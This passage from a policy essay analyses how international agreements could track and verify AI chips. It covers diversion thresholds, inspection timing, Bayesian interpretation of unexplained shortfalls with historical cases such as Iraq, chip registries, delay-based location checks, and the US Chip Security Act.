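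There is a reasonable case, then, for counting only chips that somebody has gathered together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers excluding data centres that hold only a small number of AI chips, with self-reporting and inspections to confirm how many they have. Inspectors could then concentrate on places capable of a large run and leave most universities and small firms alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities.

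The weakness of this approach is distributed training, in which separate sites work on the same model. Three sites of 5,000 chips each would have more than the 13,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶. Companies already train across several large clusters, and Epoch AI lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples. Those projects had the money for fast links between sites, so they are weak evidence that a state could do the same with hundreds of small ones. But Scher and Thiergart argue that although companies put their chips in one place for efficiency, a state breaking an agreement might accept the inefficiency of spreading them out to keep them secret. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, and that tracking chips is more reliable than looking for buildings.

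Baker, Kulp and colleagues similarly want verification to rule out "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as well as hidden data centres. The size at which a collection would matter depends on how much efficiency distributed training loses over ordinary internet connections. If it lost half, 26,000 scattered chips would be equivalent to 13,000 in one hall, so the significant quantity for scattered chips would be twice as large.

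A government could also gather scattered chips by buying or requisitioning them, and the dealers who sold them would know where to start. So it makes sense to count every missing chip, but to treat 13,000 chips lost from one site as more urgent than 13,000 lost in lots of 20. A state would have to collect the scattered chips before it could train a model with them, which would give inspectors more time.

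### The limit of 16 H100e

Scher and colleagues chose their limit of 16 H100e outside monitored sites to fit their limits on training. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, the chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring would begin, and two years to reach 10²⁴, which would be prohibited.

MIRI explains its limit of 16 H100s in its notes on the website If Anyone Builds It. It accepts that people could pass the lower threshold with undeclared chips, and relies on the two-year wait to make passing the upper one impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few private individuals would exceed the limit, and nobody would do so by accident with a few old games consoles. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, but MIRI thinks the limit might have to come down to 8, the number in a single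 server.

This is a reporting limit, closer to the IAEA's minimum size for a facility than to its significant quantity. A site with 17 chips would be illegal without being dangerous. The arithmetic behind the limit also has some gaps:

- Scher and colleagues would separately prohibit more than 10²³ operations of post-training, which is further training of a finished model. Sixteen chips could reach that in 73 days.
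- Eight groups of 16 chips have 128 between them, which is almost exactly the number needed for 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Linking them would presumably make them one illegal cluster, but each would look legal to an inspector who visited it alone. The connections between them would have to be good enough for training.
- If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then in two years 16 chips could train the equivalent of one of today's 10²⁴ models in six months.

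MIRI's draft addresses the third of these by banning much AI research. MIRI is less concerned about loose chips. The draft asks states only for a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100e, because MIRI does not expect many loose chips to be missing once states have catalogued every cluster. Evidence from China is less encouraging, since dealers there were selling a few dozen chips a month in 2024, and each such sale would be enough for a cluster over the limit.

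### How quickly inspectors would have to notice

The IAEA's detection times roughly match how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. The equivalent for chips is the time needed to install them and train a model. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre grew from 100,000 H100e at the start of September 2024 to 200,000 by the middle of the following February. That is about 600 a day, and at that rate installing 13,000 chips would take about three weeks. A state working in secret might be slower, or it might have prepared the building and its power supply in advance.

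With 90 days of training, a run of 10²⁶ would then be complete about 16 weeks after the chips disappeared. Suppose inspectors count the chips once a year, which is how often operators of nuclear plants usually take their physical inventory. A state could remove 13,000 chips the day after a count, complete three runs, and return all the chips before the next count, when the serial numbers would match and the balance would be zero.

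If counts were more frequent, a state would have to divert more chips to finish training between them. If inspectors came every 90 days and installation took three weeks, the state would have 69 days to train and would need about 17,000 chips. If they came every 45 days, it would have 24 days and need about 48,000, which would be much harder to remove unnoticed. But developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the last one, so a state could return the chips for each count and continue training afterwards. Several short diversions could then add up to one long one, as small thefts of plutonium do.

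Periodic counts would do little to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations, because 1,000 chips could exceed it in 12 days and a diverter could do so again between monthly visits. Inspectors would need seals or cameras on the chips, or a permanent presence. Scher and colleagues propose ongoing physical access at first, partly because current chips cannot reliably report what they are doing.

Inspectors also need time to find out what a discrepancy means, which took more than two years at Tokai. In the Megaspeed case, a year has passed since Bloomberg published the two counts. There is no evidence that anyone used the missing chips for a secret project, but if all 50,000 were H100s, they could have completed 15 training runs of 10²⁶ operations in a year at half speed.

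## When a shortfall is evidence of a secret programme

A count like the one at Megaspeed can show only that chips are missing. To accuse a state of running a secret programme, inspectors would also have to show where the chips are, who has them and what they are being used for.

### From a gap to an accusation

The accusation consists of five claims, and each one has an innocent alternative.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Innocent alternative |
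|---|---|---|
| Chips are missing from the records | Serial numbers that match no chip, after inspectors have cleared late deliveries, repairs and double entries | A clerical mistake, an uncertified scrapping, or a first declaration that was too high |
| The chips are in the accused state | Export records, or serial numbers that someone has read there | A dealer sold them to another country |
| Somebody has gathered them into clusters that can train a large model | An undeclared building with enough power and cooling, or orders for fast networking equipment | Hundreds of buyers own a few servers each |
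| The government controls the clusters | Payments, ownership records, official staff on site, or testimony | A company bought the chips on the gray market and hid them from its own government |
| The clusters run banned work | Usage logs, the trained model, or testimony from staff | Ordinary commercial or scientific computing |

Each claim assumes the ones above it, so the uncertainty compounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst is 90% sure that some chips really are missing. If they are, she gives a 70% chance that they are in the accused state. Assuming each earlier claim is true, she then gives a 50% chance that somebody there has gathered them into a cluster, 50% that the government controls it and 80% that it is used for banned work. The chance that all five claims are true is about 13%, although she thought each step at least as likely as not.

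A shortfall can also appear in a country other than the one that has the missing chips. If smugglers took chips from Malaysia to China, inspectors who judged states only by their shortfalls would suspect Malaysia.

It is much easier to tell who controls the material in nuclear cases, because governments run or license the few plants that handle plutonium. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could belong to a company that fears American prosecution, and the company's government may know nothing about the cluster.

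Even a cluster that a government owns may be doing permitted work. Nerve agents such as sarin have no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of past inspection regimes published by Uppsala University. So while a chemical inspector can check for a banned substance, a chip inspector has to judge what a computation is for.

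An accusation can also begin with evidence other than missing chips. If an engineer defected from a secret data centre and described it, her testimony would bear on all five claims. Inspectors could check whether the serial numbers or the number of racks she remembered fitted a shortfall already on file. If they did, the shortfall could be good corroboration of her account, even if it was weak evidence by itself.

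### What a gap is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far new evidence should change an opinion. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applied it to suspected treaty violations. For a chip shortfall it becomes

P = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

The probability of a secret programme is p before anyone counts the chips and P after inspectors find a gap they can't explain. The chance of such a gap is h if the state has a programme and f if it is honest.

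In this example, whose figures are also invented, 5% of 1,000 states, or 50, have a secret programme, and 80% of those, or 40, show a gap. Half of the 950 honest states, or 475, also show one because of smuggling and poor first counts. Only 40 of the 515 states with gaps, or about 8%, therefore have a programme. If only 5% of honest states showed a gap, there would be about 48 of them, and the share of states with gaps that have a programme would be about 46%.

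The same gap can therefore leave an inspector almost as doubtful of a secret programme as before, or raise the odds to nearly even, depending on how common gaps are among honest states. The inspector's conclusion also depends heavily on how likely they thought a secret programme was beforehand.

| Probability before the count | After a gap, if half of honest states show one | After a gap, if 5% of honest states show one |
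|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 8% | 46% |
| 20% | 29% | 80% |

Two governments with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether a state was cheating. O'Neill notes that a prior opinion is not necessarily prejudice, since it may rest on experience of the other side's aims.

Governments that want gaps to be stronger evidence of secret programmes would gain more from cleaning up the records than from improving detection. If every secret programme produced a gap, instead of four in five, the chance that a state with a gap has a secret programme would rise only from 8% to 9.5%. Reducing the share of honest states with gaps from half to one in twenty would instead raise that chance to 46%.

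A large gray market also helps a government that cheats. It could buy chips from the same dealers as everyone else and blame the dealers if inspectors noticed. It could also keep its diversion small enough to look like its neighbours' bad bookkeeping. Chips it had never declared would produce no shortfall, so the assumed 80% chance that a secret programme produces one may be too high. On these figures, if half of honest states have shortfalls, a state without one would still have about a 2% chance of having a programme, down from 5%.

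The gap can be combined with other evidence. Suppose satellites detect an undeclared building with the heat output of a data centre, and that this is 20 times as likely in a state with a programme as in one without. The 8% probability then rises to about 63%, if the two pieces of evidence are independent. They might not be, because an honest state with a big gray market is more likely to have both missing chips and unregistered private data centres. In that case, the building should raise the probability by less.

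Under O'Neill's rule, the decision to accuse depends on both the probability of a secret programme and how bad each possible mistake would be. If missing a programme is as bad as making a false accusation, a government should accuse only when the probability is above 50%. If missing one is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9%, just above the 8% probability in the example. At twenty times, it falls to about 4.8%. That is below the 5% probability the government started with, so it would accuse even before any chips were counted. People who think a secret AI project could be catastrophic may reason in this way, and better accounts would not change their minds unless they also lowered their starting estimate.

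### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to destroy its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check. A briefing by the commission, republished by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), describes what went wrong with the accounts.

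Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles and hidden another 85. It had also declared 30 "special" warheads, made for chemical or biological agents, and hidden 45. In March 1992 it admitted this but claimed that it had secretly destroyed the undeclared weapons the previous summer. Crews had blown up missiles and buried them in the desert, and melted down other items. Iraq later told the Security Council that the destruction was "entirely unrecorded", because nobody had foreseen that Iraq would need to prove it.

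UNSCOM could check parts of the story against aerial photographs. Iraq presented a document showing that 15 special warheads had arrived at Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that crews destroyed them there the next day. A photograph of Nibai from 9 July shows no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also led inspectors to the spots where it claimed to have destroyed missile launchers in July 1991, and photographs disproved that as well. Iraq then changed the date to October. For six years, until August 1997, it had coached the staff UNSCOM interviewed to repeat the false version. Other parts of Iraq's account proved correct.

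The commission listed weapons as unaccounted for, and also growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories culture bacteria. Some items were listed because documents were incomplete, others because the commission could not match fragments in the ground to a number of weapons. UNSCOM concluded only that it could not certify with confidence that Iraq had destroyed everything it claimed.

That leaves open whether Iraq still had the weapons, but the US intelligence community judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that the 2002 judgment rested almost entirely on presumption. The lack of direct evidence did not surprise analysts, because Iraq was known to be good at concealment. Senior officials also took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it had something to hide.

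After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team set up by the Pentagon and the CIA, searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004, as Charles Duelfer recounts in *Finding the Truth*. Duelfer was the CIA's adviser to the group and had been deputy chairman of UNSCOM. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that he told a Senate committee in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war. The group found that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", although Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild some of it once sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered.

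By Bayes' rule, the lists should have barely changed Washington's opinion on whether Iraq still had the weapons, because they were about as likely either way. Inspectors would have been unable to account for the weapons whether Iraq had kept them or had blown them up in the desert without keeping records.

The obstruction was weak evidence for a similar reason. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam resisted inspections mainly because he feared for his life. The United States was covertly helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to co-ordinate with people planning a coup. Inspectors wanted access to palaces where Saddam lived and to the Special Security Office, whose job was to hide weapons programmes but also to guard him. He had reason to keep them out whether or not he had any weapons.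 Some American analysts raised this possibility at the time.

The officials who distrusted Iraq had good reason to, since it had lied repeatedly and they were right about its intentions. Their high starting estimate was defensible, but they were wrong to treat the missing items and the obstruction as strong further support for it.

The same could happen with chips that owners scrap without certificates. A state that scrapped old servers before an agreement and threw away the paperwork would have no way to prove it later. UNSCOM could at least dig up the remains of Iraq's missiles, but a recycler that shreds a chip may leave nothing with a serial number on it.

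### Gaps that came from real programmes

Iraq is also the best example of the opposite error. For several years after 1991 it hid most of its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear one. Its declarations in those years were false in the way a suspicious reader would have guessed, and an inspector who blamed every inconsistency on wartime chaos would have been wrong. Coe and Vaynman report that the hidden parts came to light only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

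North Korea's declared plutonium never matched its waste, and the country later built nuclear weapons. South Africa had both a uranium discrepancy and a weapons programme, but the programme did not explain the discrepancy. Most of the plutonium missing at Tokai was stuck in the equipment.

Inspectors can't use such cases to calculate a rate that would replace the invented 80% and 50% with real figures. The famous cases are the ones that led to a crisis, and most unexplained differences that inspectors eventually resolved never became public. There is even less of a record for chips, and nobody yet knows the cause of the gap at Megaspeed.

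The cases differ mostly in the evidence that came with the gap. Inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's story, and aerial photographs contradicted Iraq's. A false explanation is stronger evidence of a secret programme than a missing record, because honest people lose records more often than they invent them. But it doesn't prove the worst explanation. Iraq lied about when it had destroyed its launchers, but according to its later account, it had destroyed them.

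### Where to set the trigger

An agreement needs some rule, written or informal, for how large an unexplained shortfall has to be before the other states respond. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that have agreed to hold back production but can observe only the market price. When the price falls, the firms can't tell whether a member has secretly sold more or demand is weak. If they ignored every fall, cheating would be profitable, so they start a price war for a set period whenever the price drops below a trigger level. In the model, this deters every firm from cheating, but price wars still break out when demand is weak enough.

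Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest state's unexplained shortfall averages 5,000 chips a year, and that the chance of a shortfall larger than a given size halves with roughly every 3,500 chips added to that size. A cheating state removes 13,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, on top of whatever innocent shortfall it has.

| Shortfall that triggers a response | False alarm for one honest state in a year | At least one false alarm in ten years | Alarm if the state removes 13,000 chips |
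|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 37% | 99% | Certain |
| 13,000 | 7% | 54% | Certain |
| 20,000 | 2% | 17% | 25% |
| 25,000 | 0.7% | 7% | 9% |

With a trigger of 13,000 chips, an agreement among 20 honest states would produce at least one false alarm in nearly four years out of five, even though that trigger looks reasonable for a single state. If each alarm brought sanctions or led the accusing state to resume its own banned work, the agreement would probably not last long. Raising the trigger to 25,000 would make false alarms rare, but a cheater would then have a 91% chance of taking enough chips for a large training run unnoticed.

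A state that knew the trigger could do better still by taking chips more slowly. With the trigger at 20,000, taking 6,500 chips in each of two years would cut its total risk of an alarm from 25% to 13%. Inspectors could respond by keeping a running total, but innocent shortfalls would add up in it too.

False alarms are damaging partly because of how the accused state reacts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, survey models in which two sides would both prefer peace, but each fears that the other may be a "bad type" that always acts aggressively. A peaceful action has a small chance of looking hostile. If neither side knows what the other has observed, a state can suffer retaliation for something it did not do, conclude that its rival is the aggressor and retaliate in turn. One mistaken observation can start a long conflict, which in some versions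 is permanent. An earlier analysis by Andrew Kydd had suggested that such spirals between peaceful states would be a small share of conflicts, especially with better information. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that in a repeated game these spirals can remain fairly likely even as mistaken observations become extremely rare.

Inspectors have reason to give the accused state the same figures as its accusers, at the same time. A government that learns of its 20,000-chip shortfall only when it is sanctioned may sincerely believe the sanctions are unprovoked, particularly if private smugglers took the chips. If it had the figures earlier, it would at least know what it had to explain.

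Many studies of verification leave out false alarms. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a monitoring state may fail to notice that its rival is arming, but it never wrongly concludes that it is. They add in a note that a modest rate of false positives would not change their results much, but that higher rates would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. Chip accounts would probably start with a high rate of false positives because the gray market is so large.

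A low threshold does less harm if crossing it leads only to a closer look. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger inspections, so that no state has to make an accusation. They observe that states have historically not used formal challenge inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally. But even an inspection burdens the inspected state, as Iraq's case shows.

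### Better checks and more doubt

O'Neill constructed an example in which better verification leaves more doubt. In his game, a state decides whether to cheat, and an observer sees a single indicator that reads either "guilty" or "innocent". Both sides know how accurate the indicator is.

| | Poor indicator | Better indicator |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading if the state is cheating | 30% | 76% |
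| "Guilty" reading if the state is complying | 20% | 10% |
| How often the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

The better indicator deters most cheating. Because few states would now cheat, a "guilty" reading leaves the observer with even odds that the state did. The observer is still much better off, because there is far less cheating and an "innocent" reading is now useful evidence. These numbers depend on the values O'Neill chose for each side, and he offers them only to show that the effect is possible. In another example, a better indicator slightly increases cheating, from 12.5% to 14.3%, because the observer becomes more cautious about accusing, but both sides still prefer it.

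For chips, this qualifies the benefit of cleaner records. The 46% in the earlier example assumes that the starting probability stays at 5%. If a good register deterred most would-be cheaters and the starting probability fell to 1%, a gap would raise it only to 14%. A gap would then be weaker evidence than the optimists promised, even though the register was deterring cheating.

### Who decides what is adequate

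O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to produce as little ambiguity as possible. Under Kennedy, Nixon and Carter, the American standard had been that checks should allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. O'Neill thought the older standard was right because it concerns the consequences of cheating rather than how certain the inspecting government feels. He also saw that "no ambiguity" appealed as a slogan to people who wanted to block worthwhile agreements.

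In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers the same problem for an agreement between the United States and China to declare all AI training runs above a certain size. He relies on Nancy Gallagher, who argues in her history of nuclear verification that technical evidence limits the range of reasonable answers but politicians decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were judgments about how much doubt a government would tolerate, and neither came from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the tests that would have needed inspections.

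Opponents of a full ban also argued that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents used the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult the method would be to carry out. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, in which some objections will reveal real defects and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

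Opponents of an agreement on chips could quote the high end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, and supporters could quote the low end. Opponents could also demand that inspectors detect the loss of 130 chips instead of 13,000, citing the progress of algorithms. The calculation behind that demand would be the same whether they were honestly worried or trying to make any agreement impossible.

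Meeting such demands usually means more access, and access that shows whether a state is complying may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason why arms control is rare. Agreements are possible when a rival can check compliance from outside, as with the battleships of the 1920s, or when inspections reveal little beyond compliance. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks were.

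With chips, the later claims in the chain require access to much more sensitive information. Serial numbers reveal roughly how much computing power a state has and where it is, which a government may already consider sensitive. To show that a cluster runs banned work, inspectors might need its usage records, its network traffic and details of the training itself. Daley warns that this information could reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computers, which sites do national-security work and how a company organises its most valuable process. Better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also let them infer more secrets from the same data. He describes a loop in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access.

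Coe and Vaynman put less weight on domestic politics than Gallagher does. They think hawks are an obstacle mainly because each state refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks, so less revealing inspections would solve much of the political problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles supports their view. Early in the talks the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides later agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Americans accepted that some violations could go unnoticed.

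Data centres have no equivalent sensor that two rival governments would both trust. Until someone builds one, a state's refusal to open a building where inspectors suspect the missing chips are held will be hard to interpret, because a government would refuse whether the building held a secret AI project or a codebreaking operation.

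## Registries, location checks and procedures for unexplained shortfalls

Governments would face fewer refusals of that kind if fewer chips went missing for innocent reasons. A registry of serial numbers, records of who holds each chip, on-site audits, and remote location checks would help. Some chips would still be missing, so an agreement also needs rules for dealing with them. States will find those rules easier to write before anyone is under suspicion.

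| Measure | Part of the chip balance it improves | Chips it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Opening stock and production | Chips that nobody entered |
| Custody records | Imports, exports and destruction | Chips that moved without a record |
| On-site audits | Chips found | Chips at sites the auditors do not know about |
| Location checks | Chips found, and exports that nobody declared | Chips that are boxed, switched off or offline |

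### Registries and custody records

A chip registry would have one entry for each chip, with its serial number, model, owner and location. A registry needs no new hardware because makers already number their products, which is how Gigabyte traced the rack in Shanghai. If factories entered every chip before selling it, inspectors would not have to estimate production from revenue.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a registry the first phase of a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, followed by custody records and random audits, and then by security features on the chips. Only states that accepted international safeguards could import the most advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. This incentive is weaker for China, which makes its own chips. Belfield also points out that few companies would have to co-operate, since many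 steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

Custody records track a chip after it leaves the factory. Each time it changes hands, the sender and the recipient confirm the same serial number, and the entry stays open until both have done so. Inspectors would see a chip in transit as an open entry naming both parties. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, they would know who had last signed for it.

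A registry of finished chips would not include bare dies like those Huawei obtained from TSMC through an intermediary. Scher and colleagues would therefore start monitoring when a factory makes the processor and its memory, and continue through packaging, testing and assembly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes tracking components, and adds checks on buyers' identities.

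Checks on buyers matter because a custody record is of little use if the buyer is a front for someone else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026), an IAPS report, recommends that exporters use software to search company filings for links between a buyer and restricted firms. This can prevent a sale to a buyer with such links, but it doesn't show what a buyer does with the chips afterwards.

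### On-site audits

Only an auditor can open a box in a warehouse or confirm that the machine in a rack is the one in the register. Avellar considers visits effective but thinks they take too much staff time for routine use, and would reserve them for risky exports. An auditor could instead direct an employee through the building on a video call, which is cheaper but easier to stage.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would do this work, but it has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, which Avellar does not expect to be enough. BIS could get round this by accrediting private auditors, but no such scheme exists yet.

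An international body would have a similar problem. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. If the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were all H100s in racks of 72, there would be about 280,000 racks to seal, so inspectors would have to rely on random samples and put seals only where they mattered most.

Sellers can do some of the counting. Jensen Huang said in November 2026 that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An inspector would need the total and the serial numbers to check that claim.

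### Measuring distance by delay

A location check uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have produced, using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

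If the answer reaches a landmark in Kuala Lumpur after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 400 km. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 km away, so an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Checks from several landmarks narrow the area further.

A fast answer shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The check is therefore more reliable for confirming a chip's declared location than for showing that the chip is elsewhere.

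Location checks are also imprecise. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, report that early versions locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a lawful chip there might set off an alarm while a smuggled one just across the border might not. The experts they consulted thought the checks would be most useful for triage, since an agency could start with chips that appeared in the wrong country or stopped responding.

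If a country had 100,000 registered chips, and 2% of them did not report their location in any given month because owners were repairing, moving or storing them, inspectors would have 2,000 chips to ask about, with a last known place and date for each. Nobody has published that information for Megaspeed's sites, so investigators have to reconstruct it from customs forms and leases.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system of this kind would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 32 of the chips in the Supermicro case. That presumably excludes the cost of following up alarms. Avellar thinks regulators could have such checks working in about a year, but warns that they show little while chips are being shipped or stored. Google reportedly already does something similar to protect its own TPUs from theft (Tom's Hardware,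 *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, citing Reuters).

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers install a program on their servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The tool works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but confirms a chip's identity cryptographically only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged that the tool would do little against smuggling as long as operators could decline to use it.

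On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so coverage is probably below 2%. The company has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

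### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require checks like these. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and by November 2026 the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to stay in the final package. The reporter Maggie Eastland writes that the act would mainly require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring the inventory. Her sources said the negotiators had made only minimal changes, but by 4 December they had not released the final text. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for half a century.

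Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This may be the most useful duty for a future agreement, because it would create a dated list of suspected losses.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives also argue that compulsory tracking would deter foreign buyers and shift sales to Chinese competitors.

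Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said otherwise in private. In technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. He has an interest in the bill's passage, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account easier to believe. The association may still be right to use the word "untested", because Nvidia has installed the tool for customers who agreed to it, and nobody has published a trial with owners who had something to hide.

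The bill's wording leaves the Commerce Department a wide choice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) is based on the version that a House committee passed in March, which would accept any one of about four mechanisms, including signals from the chip and "periodic" on-site audits or inventories. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, and an operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. IAEA inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason. The objection is sound, though the department could fix the problem in its own rules without another vote in Congress.

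Rehman also objects that the timetable is too slow. The March text gave the department a year to impose the basic requirement, while the 2025 version gave it 180 days. Stronger mechanisms could take four years, two for a study and two more to make them compulsory. The text also allows the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but does not require it to. Such a record would be the closest thing yet to an opening count of American chips abroad, and Rehman wants it made mandatory because it could later help to verify a treaty.

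The act would leave two gaps for a restraint agreement. It applies to chips that leave the United States, so it would not cover chips in American data centres or those that Huawei makes, and it provides no way to stop a diverted chip from working. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to confirm a licence before going online.

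### Why old chips still matter

All of these measures work best on new chips, and searching for the old ones may be unnecessary. The number of new chips is growing so quickly that the old ones will soon be a small share of the total. For example, if a registry recorded every new chip from a day when the world had 40 million H100e, but missed 5% of the existing stock, 2 million H100e would remain unregistered.

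| Years after the registry starts | World stock (H100e) | Untracked share | Runs of 10²⁶ the untracked chips could do in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 million | 5% | About 150 |
| 1 | 100 million | 2% | About 150 |
| 2 | 250 million | 0.8% | About 150 |
| 3 | 625 million | 0.3% | About 150 |

The untracked share shrinks to almost nothing, but the untracked chips can still do the same number of training runs. Scher and colleagues answer the objection this way, arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. I think they are right about an agreement that bans training above a fixed size, since one hidden run breaks it however many chips everyone else has. The share matters more to a government whose main worry is that a rival will overtake it.

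The table also assumes that chip production keeps growing, which an agreement might prevent. MIRI's draft would let its governing council limit annual AI chip production to replacements and a modest expansion. If the stock stayed at 40 million and owners replaced a fifth of the original chips every year, 40% of the stock would still predate the registry after three years.

Scher and colleagues put the usual life of an AI chip at only a few years. But even if half of the 2 million failed within three years, the rest could still do more than 70 runs in 90 days.

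A software update could bring some old chips under location checks. Fleet Intelligence works on the Hopper generation, but its published coverage does not include the A100, which made up about a third of the chips in the CNAS smuggling model. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips with monitoring features in one to two years, but only if inspectors were already tracking those chips. Owners can also decline an update. Retrofitting would therefore improve the accounts of chips that inspectors have already found but do little to find the others.

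### MIRI's rules on sites, transfers and scrap

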